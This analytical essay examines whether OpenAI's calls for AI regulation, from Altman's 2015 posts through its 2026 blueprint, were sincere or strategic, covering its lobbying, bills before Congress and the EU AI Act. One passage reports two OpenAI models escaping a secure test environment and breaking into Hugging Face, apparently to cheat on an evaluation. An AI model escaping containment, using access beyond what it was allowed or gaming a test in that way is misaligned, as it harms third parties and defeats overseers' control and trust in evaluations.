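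The Next Web listed compulsory evaluation gates among OpenAI's September demands, but Lehane mentioned such a gate only as a safeguard that OpenAI had adopted for its own model Astra, before wider use inside the company. He did not ask Congress to require one or say that an official should control it, so his remarks do not show that the company had moved closer to prior approval.

Lehane came closest to supporting a government veto when he wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". A legally binding bar would restrict a company more than a requirement for approval before release, since it could halt a model's training. Lehane did not say who would decide when a developer had reached the bar.

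Evaluations can lead to government action even when the evaluators have no veto. thezvi predicted that if test results were alarming enough, the government would act whether or not the law authorized it, and the leading laboratories would cooperate. The Commerce Department's ban on Anthropic's models, ten days after the blueprint, appeared to support that prediction. OpenAI's proposal would have given officials better information for such decisions without giving companies a legal process for contesting them.

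### Who would bear the cost

Lehane wanted frontier requirements to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and to spare startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also warned against turning frontier safety into "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. Altman had offered startups a similar assurance in 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) again asked California to exempt smaller developers, saying that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

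OpenAI has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt startups and open models, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted regulation to keep them out. This is stronger evidence against that motive than its opposition to SB 1047, because OpenAI is now proposing the terms itself. But Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's additions to SB 53 could create a "moat" if they eventually applied to more companies. Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

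The Next Web made the charge more forcefully, arguing that a large company could easily meet the proposed requirements while a smaller one would have to "build a department" to do so. This argument overlooks the exemption for startups, but it could be true of a company just large enough to be covered.

How unequal the burden would be depends on which costs are largest. Kimura pointed to teams, policies and committees, which cost roughly the same at any size. But OpenAI said in Fortune that its own safeguards also needed "meaningful compute", and that cost grows with the amount of training a company does. In an invented example, compliance might cost every company $20 million a year in staff, whatever its size, and also add 3 percent to its spending on computation, an amount that rises with the spending.

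| Developer | Annual spending on computation | Cost of compliance | Share of that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $20 billion | $620 million | 3.1% |
| Small covered developer | $400 million | $32 million | 8% |
| Exempt startup | $50 million | $0 | 0% |

Relative to spending, the small covered developer's burden is about two and a half times the leader's, and the startup has none. Rules like these could help OpenAI against its weakest large competitors. They would not hinder a startup until it grew large enough to be covered.

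One proposal in the blueprint could restrict competition more directly. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, and to avoid buying products built on such systems for sensitive work. An established American developer with a CAISI agreement would easily qualify. A Chinese developer, or a newcomer waiting for an understaffed agency to evaluate its system, might lose the government as a customer. OpenAI did not explain whether a model released because CAISI missed its deadline would count as evaluated.

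Companies can also gain from helping to write the rules. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work with frontier developers on its measures of self-improvement, and Lehane proposed that the leading laboratories start developing common standards even without the government. Lawmakers may well need the developers' knowledge, but a laboratory that helps design a test will find it easier to pass. The Next Web noted that the companies that had already read the government's secret rules for reviewing models were the incumbents.

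### Why OpenAI moved when it did

OpenAI says it changed its position because AI capabilities advanced. By September it had evidence that its AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Astra had also reached the level at which OpenAI believed a model could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until the company had stronger security. A sincere supporter of regulation should explain a change of mind, and this explanation is much better than the one Altman gave the Senate in 2025.

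Safety failures are another possible explanation for this support. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's August request to California and its September call both concerned this kind of event, including the duty to notify an organization whose systems a model had entered. The incident almost certainly influenced those requests, but it cannot explain the June blueprint, which came a month earlier.

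This explanation overlaps with OpenAI's own, because the break-in was evidence of what the models could do. The break-in also gave the company a reason to repair its reputation. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the August request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. Investors' opinions matter especially to a company planning a share sale, but having this motive doesn't prove that it led OpenAI to make the request.

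The incident also made stricter rules more likely. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against dangerous models (Office of Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. The Next Web observed that OpenAI had praised state experiments but had not commented on Florida's proposal.

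We would expect a company trying to shape regulation to ask for moderate rules at such a moment. Five days after Lehane's call, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself. OpenAI may simply have wanted Congress to pass something before it adjourned, as Lehane said, but a company that mainly wanted demanding rules would probably have shared some of that concern.

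The November elections gave OpenAI another reason to act. According to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Lehane's team had been collecting proposals since August for a campaign to begin right after the vote, in which Democrats were likely to win the House. The company was also trying to influence 2028 presidential candidates. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that OpenAI was acting urgently because capabilities were advancing, although he also called the elections an "electoral portal from one era to the next".

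The blueprint came before the summer's incidents and the election planning, so neither can fully explain OpenAI's change of position. By June, however, OpenAI already had state laws to comply with, and politicians were more worried about AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dated a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April. New evidence about AI and new political pressure arrived together, so it is very hard to tell from the timing which one moved the company.

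### Speed limits and the bills before Congress

The campaign Lehane described would include mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful AI systems, meant to keep people in control of them. OpenAI planned to press Congress on the idea during the session that opened on November 9. As VandeHei and Allen reported it, the plan did not specify who would set a limit or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. A limit enforced by a regulator would be close to the veto Altman had rejected, while limits that companies set for themselves would change little.

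OpenAI has been clearest about the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, with four cosponsors from both parties, after turning the oversight provisions of a June draft into a separate bill. Bullock had judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. Lehane praised many of the draft's provisions in July without raising that objection.

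In September Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, in particular its requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS News described this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI had asked for such a mandate in its June blueprint, so the new step was to support one in an actual bill, although it did not endorse the whole bill. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

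Congress had not passed any of the main proposals by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ from OpenAI's blueprint on both points, which mattered to the company. OpenAI's known support for the FRONTIER Act covers the audits but not the power to block a model.

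OpenAI has no known public position on the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so OpenAI would have to abandon Altman's June position to support it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. OpenAI's response to giving the government power to enforce such a limit would help show what Lehane meant by "speed limit."

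## The argument that the 2023 request was strategic

Some critics concluded from OpenAI's later opposition to SB 1047 and to government approval of models that the company had never meant Altman's 2023 request for licenses. They may be right, but a company's actions in 2024 or 2025 are indirect evidence of what it intended earlier. OpenAI's lobbying on AI regulation before Altman testified, and Altman's writing on the subject before OpenAI existed, are more direct evidence of his intentions.

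### Two senses of "strategic"

Nearly every request a company makes of a legislature is strategic in the weak sense that the company expects to gain from it, but such a request can still be sincere. An airline, for example, may want safety inspections both because they reassure passengers and because they prevent crashes.

The stronger claim is that OpenAI never meant to accept binding rules. The request was strategic if, when Altman made it, the company intended to resist rules about as demanding as those he requested once a legislature proposed them.

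This is close to the shaping reading, in which OpenAI wanted only light rules. The moat reading implies the opposite, that OpenAI wanted the licensing law to pass because it hoped licenses would keep out competitors. In the opportunist reading, Altman had no plan to fight licenses later, so evidence that he tells audiences what they want to hear does not show a strategy in the strict sense, though critics often use it that way.

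### From later opposition to earlier intent

AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* (2025) argues briefly from the industry's later conduct. The institute wrote that the industry's "fickle policy promises" had revealed its true character, and that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision in just fifteen months". The interval is correct, but SB 1047, the bill in question, was hardly minor.

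The argument assumes that a company that meant the request in May 2023 would still have supported a similar bill in August 2024, a premise critics rarely defend. A company can change its mind, or dislike something new in the bill, as OpenAI may have disliked SB 1047's liability provisions. Control of the company can also shift. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and soon took him back. *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025) quoted the journalist Karen Hao's judgment that OpenAI had since become secretive and aggressively commercial. If she is right, OpenAI's priorities changed between Altman's Senate appearance and its opposition to SB 1047.

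Some invented numbers show how much the missing premise matters. Suppose a company that never meant to accept strict rules had an 80 percent chance of opposing a bill like SB 1047, and a company that did mean to accept them had a 40 percent chance. Someone who first thought OpenAI was equally likely to be either kind of company should, after seeing it oppose the bill, put the chance that it never meant to accept strict rules at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent. If sincere companies change their minds more often, so that the second figure is 60 percent, the chance falls to 57 percent.

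AI Now's own explanation is that support for guardrails fell away as "the center of power" shifted toward deregulation. That sounds more like opportunism than a plan. It also fits the dates poorly, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. AI Now saw early signs of the shift late in Biden's term, but its main example is a speech from October, after OpenAI had opposed the bill.

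### What Altman wrote in 2015

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was president of the startup investor Y Combinator. He argued in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post, he called for the United States and every other government to regulate the technology's development, as Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on March 6.

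Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* called for a new agency to regulate machine intelligence, because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Past a certain point, the rules could confine development to computers cut off from outside networks. They could also require a person to approve each round of self-improvement and outsiders to review parts of the code. He doubted that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents, but thought them worth trying.

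These posts are the best evidence that Altman's concern was sincere. When he wrote them, he had no AI company to protect, and he asked for an agency and outside review eight years before he asked the Senate for them. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the idea to protect ChatGPT.

They are weaker evidence that he would accept strict rules in practice. He gave up nothing by supporting regulation in 2015, when he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. He believed governments often regulate technology too much and wanted "minimal drag on innovation". That is similar to the "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" he asked for in 2025. His view of foreign competition did change. In 2015 he did not think "a little bit of regulation" could make American companies lose their lead, but by 2024 OpenAI was citing competition with China as a reason to reject a state bill.

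On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI", a nonprofit effort that might build the technology before Google did. He added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk's lawsuit against Altman made the email public, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. Two former employees criticized OpenAI in 2024 over the email's promise to support regulation.

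The email was private, but Altman was pitching a project to a rich man who feared AI, and a promise to support regulation was likely to please him. The email is about as consistent with opportunism as with sincerity.

jeanne-s wrote in 2026 that by 2022, "aggressively support" had become "lobby against". This may sound like a finding from internal documents, but it rests on OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act and not on any record of a decision inside the company. jeanne-s also put a threat to leave Europe in the same account of 2022, though Altman made that remark in May 2023.

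### The lobbying on Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, published in April 2021, did not mention general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024). A year later, the French government, then chairing the council of member states, and committees of the European Parliament had both proposed amendments to cover it. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes OpenAI's response, drawing on documents that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests.

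The Act puts its heaviest requirements, including traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that the law would put general-purpose systems in that class. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what good regulation should look like.

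OpenAI answered in September with a seven-page white paper for European officials. It wrote that its language model GPT-3 was not high risk by itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses, and proposed wording for several clauses.

| What the 2022 drafts would have done | What OpenAI proposed | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt providers that rule out high-risk uses, unless they have reason to expect misuse | Exempt them if they also assess the risk of misuse periodically and take "reasonable mitigation measures" | Did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk; set fewer duties for "foundation models" |
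| Class systems as high risk if their text could pass for a person's | Drop this and rely on the duty to disclose AI-generated content | Dropped it |
| Class AI for recruitment and for assessing students as high risk | Cover systems that make decisions about people or evaluate them, but not those that draft job descriptions or exam questions | Exempted systems that merely assist human decisions |

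OpenAI had a good argument that, under the draft, a company could lose its exemption by investigating how people might misuse its model and keep the exemption by avoiding the question. But OpenAI's replacement did not specify who would judge whether a company's assessments and precautions were adequate.

Daniel Leufer of the advocacy group Access Now summarized the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI did offer to have some of its practices written into law, though in exchange for avoiding much heavier duties.

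OpenAI also wanted to be able to modify a system for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If the change proved harmful, the company would reverse it and get an assessment before trying again. OpenAI was thus already worried about regulatory delay eight months before Altman endorsed licenses. It still supported some strict rules. It agreed that AI used to make hiring decisions should count as high risk, and it wanted officials to be able to add new high-risk uses quickly.

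After Parliament approved its text, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI told him that European policymakers had requested the white paper and that the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

Parliament's text was still a negotiating position. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explained in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the final Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models and has a further category for the most capable ones. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label for its models, but the Act still regulates them. By then the white paper was out of date. OpenAI had sent it two months before releasing ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised the EU's legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) wrote in *General-purpose AI regulation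 and the European Union AI Act*.

OpenAI's influence is also hard to judge. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. The software trade group BSA and other industry associations went further and urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022). The US government argued that risk-management duties for every provider would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, as Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reported. OpenAI was a small company, and European officials may well have made the same changes without its white paper.

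### Whether the lobbying contradicted the request

The documents don't quite support Marcus's claim that OpenAI was lobbying to water down the AI Act "even as" Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation. OpenAI sent its proposals in September 2022, and the last meeting Perrigo described was on March 31, 2023, before Altman testified in May. At that meeting, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and told officials that a model could be made to withhold information on creating dangerous substances. Altman came closer to what Marcus described in the month he testified, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

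The two positions are consistent if Altman wanted strict rules only for future systems, because Europe was proposing heavy duties for existing ones. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority for AI projects above a high threshold, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman and his co-authors, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, thought existing systems posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies and did not need such oversight.

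Even if this defense is correct, Joanna Bryson was right that OpenAI was asking governments to leave its present products alone. A company that wanted light regulation would ask for that, but so would one that sincerely thought the danger lay ahead. The white paper is the strongest evidence from before the hearing for the shaping reading, but it supports that reading only moderately.

The May 2023 post also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. In November 2026 OpenAI was preparing a campaign for "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. Because the idea lasted three years, it probably had some real support inside the company, which counts against the view that OpenAI was improvising. By that November, though, Brockman had helped to fund the largest political campaign for light regulation.

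### Altman and his audiences

At the 2023 hearing, Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity. Two years later, Marcus thought he had been wrong to believe Altman, whom he called "phenomenal at reading the room". Some of his evidence was about Altman's general honesty. For example, Altman had told senators that he had no equity in OpenAI but had not mentioned an indirect stake through Y Combinator.

Marcus's verdict supports the opportunist reading. If Altman tells each audience what it wants to hear, he could have resisted regulation later without having planned to in 2023. jeanne-s reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's leaders, who talked about competition with China when speaking to intelligence officials and about international coordination when speaking to people worried about safety. Altman also gave $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund and called Trump's deregulatory approach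 "a very refreshing change".

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that senators had mainly discussed how to rein in AI when Altman testified under Biden, and how to build it faster when he testified under Trump. The post's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". This is also the opportunist reading, but milder than Marcus's, since most executives adjust what they say to the government of the day.

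Mowshowitz's own judgment was harsher. He described a "pivot to jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation" and thought that "sensible regulation" seemed to mean none at all, "as per usual". Calling this a pivot implies that Altman's position had changed, whereas the shaping reading would be correct if OpenAI had only ever wanted regulation in name.

The change of administration explains OpenAI's 2025 testimony well but explains little of what the company did earlier, because OpenAI wrote its European white paper and opposed SB 1047 under Biden. This is no criticism of Wildeford, who was explaining only the testimony. If opportunism explains the earlier actions too, OpenAI must have been responding to more than a change of president. When it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, its audience was a group of prominent California Democrats who had already come out against the bill.

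Mowshowitz also expected Congress's indifference to AI risk to change rapidly at some point. By 2026 it had, and OpenAI began to ask for mandatory rules. Altman would have made much the same request whether he was following the political mood or planning to keep regulation light, so the request is little evidence for either explanation over the other.

### The wider case that AI companies weaken rules

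Academic critics have studied the industry as a whole. Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles. They selected 25 at random from articles they had shared with one another and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025.

| | 25 articles the researchers had collected | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
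| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention officials moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The Reuters figures are more useful because Birhane and colleagues collected the other articles for what they showed about regulation and capture. But the Reuters articles all came from a single news agency and had headlines containing words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" and "regulation". The researchers acknowledged that their sample may be biased.

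Deciding what counts as a capture mechanism was also difficult. Two researchers read each article independently. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and completely different ones in 35. They then discussed their differences and kept only the instances they agreed on. Discussion corrects careless mistakes, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could have reached a rather different total.

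The study makes it plausible that AI companies commonly try to weaken or evade rules. It does not measure whether they succeed, and Birhane and colleagues made no causal claims. It also cannot show what OpenAI intended in May 2023, five months before the period the Reuters articles cover.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that AI safety work, such as evaluations and alignment techniques, can weaken regulation more subtly, by directing regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. The paper uses a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing networks were undermining copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law, for instance by designing a product that falls outside its terms, and trying to change it, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety work can also be a way to change the law.

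In one of their examples, OpenAI advised the US government in 2023 to help develop the "nascent" practice of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The next year, Anthropic cited the immaturity of such tests as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI's white paper fits their account even better, because the company called its own safeguards "industry-leading" and then argued that the law should not class its models as high risk.

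Yew and Judge wrote about what these safety measures do for a company, whatever it intends. They did not argue that the measures fail or that companies describe them dishonestly. Their paper therefore supports the claim that OpenAI's positions were strategic in the weak sense. A developer can believe, correctly, that tests are too immature to write into law and still benefit from the delay.

### Whether the claim can fail

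Critics have treated OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 as proof that it never wanted regulation. When it asked for regulation in 2026, some described the request as an attempt to burden competitors or repair its reputation. If both opposition and support count as evidence that the company is acting strategically, neither is a test of that claim.

The objection can be stated precisely using probability theory. Before OpenAI takes a position on a bill, the probability that the 2023 request was strategic must equal the average of its probability if OpenAI supports the bill and its probability if OpenAI opposes it, weighted by how likely each position is. So if opposing the bill would make the claim more probable, supporting it must make the claim less probable.

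In the SB 1047 example above, the claim starts with a probability of 50 percent, and opposition, which had a 60 percent chance, raises it to 67 percent. Support would have lowered it to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent. The average of the two results, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.6 × 67 percent + 0.4 × 25 percent, which is 50 percent again. A critic who says that OpenAI's opposition was revealing must therefore admit that its support would have counted in the company's favor.

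jeanne-s's version of the claim is especially hard to refute. It holds that whenever a binding rule comes up, OpenAI opposes it, lobbies to weaken it, funds politicians who block it, or supports alternatives that protect the company from accountability. Hardly any response is left except unconditional support. jeanne-s had complained that OpenAI's preference for better regulation was unfalsifiable, and the complaint applies to this claim too.

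Birhane and colleagues' list of mechanisms has a milder form of the same problem. It includes both playing down risks and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action. A company could do either, but whether it is ethics washing depends on what counts as meaningful action, and critics and companies rarely agree about that.

A company's support for a law can still be suspicious if the details suit the company. AI Now objected to an early version of California's SB 813 because it would have let AI companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defense against lawsuits. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 in September 2026. If the final bill kept such a defense, the endorsement is poor evidence that OpenAI had accepted accountability. But a critic making this argument has to point to the provision and cannot infer a bad motive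 from the endorsement alone.

The claim becomes testable once its supporters name the conduct that would have counted against it.

| Conduct that would have counted against the claim | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Campaign for the licensing regime that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in September 2023 | No known campaign |
| Support SB 1047, or propose an equally demanding law in its place | Opposed it and named much milder federal bills |
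| Oppose the 2025 moratorium on state laws because it had no federal replacement | No known public opposition |
| Endorse a demanding state bill before it became law | Endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in 2026 |
| Ask for compulsory tests and audits | Asked for both in June 2026 |
| Accept that an official could block a release | Rejected this in 2025 and 2026 |

The Blumenthal and Hawley proposal was the fairest of these tests. Two of the senators who had questioned Altman put it forward four months after the hearing, and it included the kind of rule he had requested. It also came before OpenAI's board changed and before a new administration shifted attitudes in Washington. A company that badly wanted licensing would probably have fought for the proposal, but OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence than opposition would have been, since the proposal never came close to passing.

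If OpenAI's opposition in 2024 is only indirect evidence of what it intended in 2023, so is its support in 2026, three years after the hearing, when the company faced state laws and unpredictable federal intervention. Records from the spring of 2023 would be far more informative. Musk's lawsuit produced the 2015 email in which Altman promised to support all regulation. A message in which OpenAI's staff discussed how to respond to an actual licensing bill could settle most of the argument.
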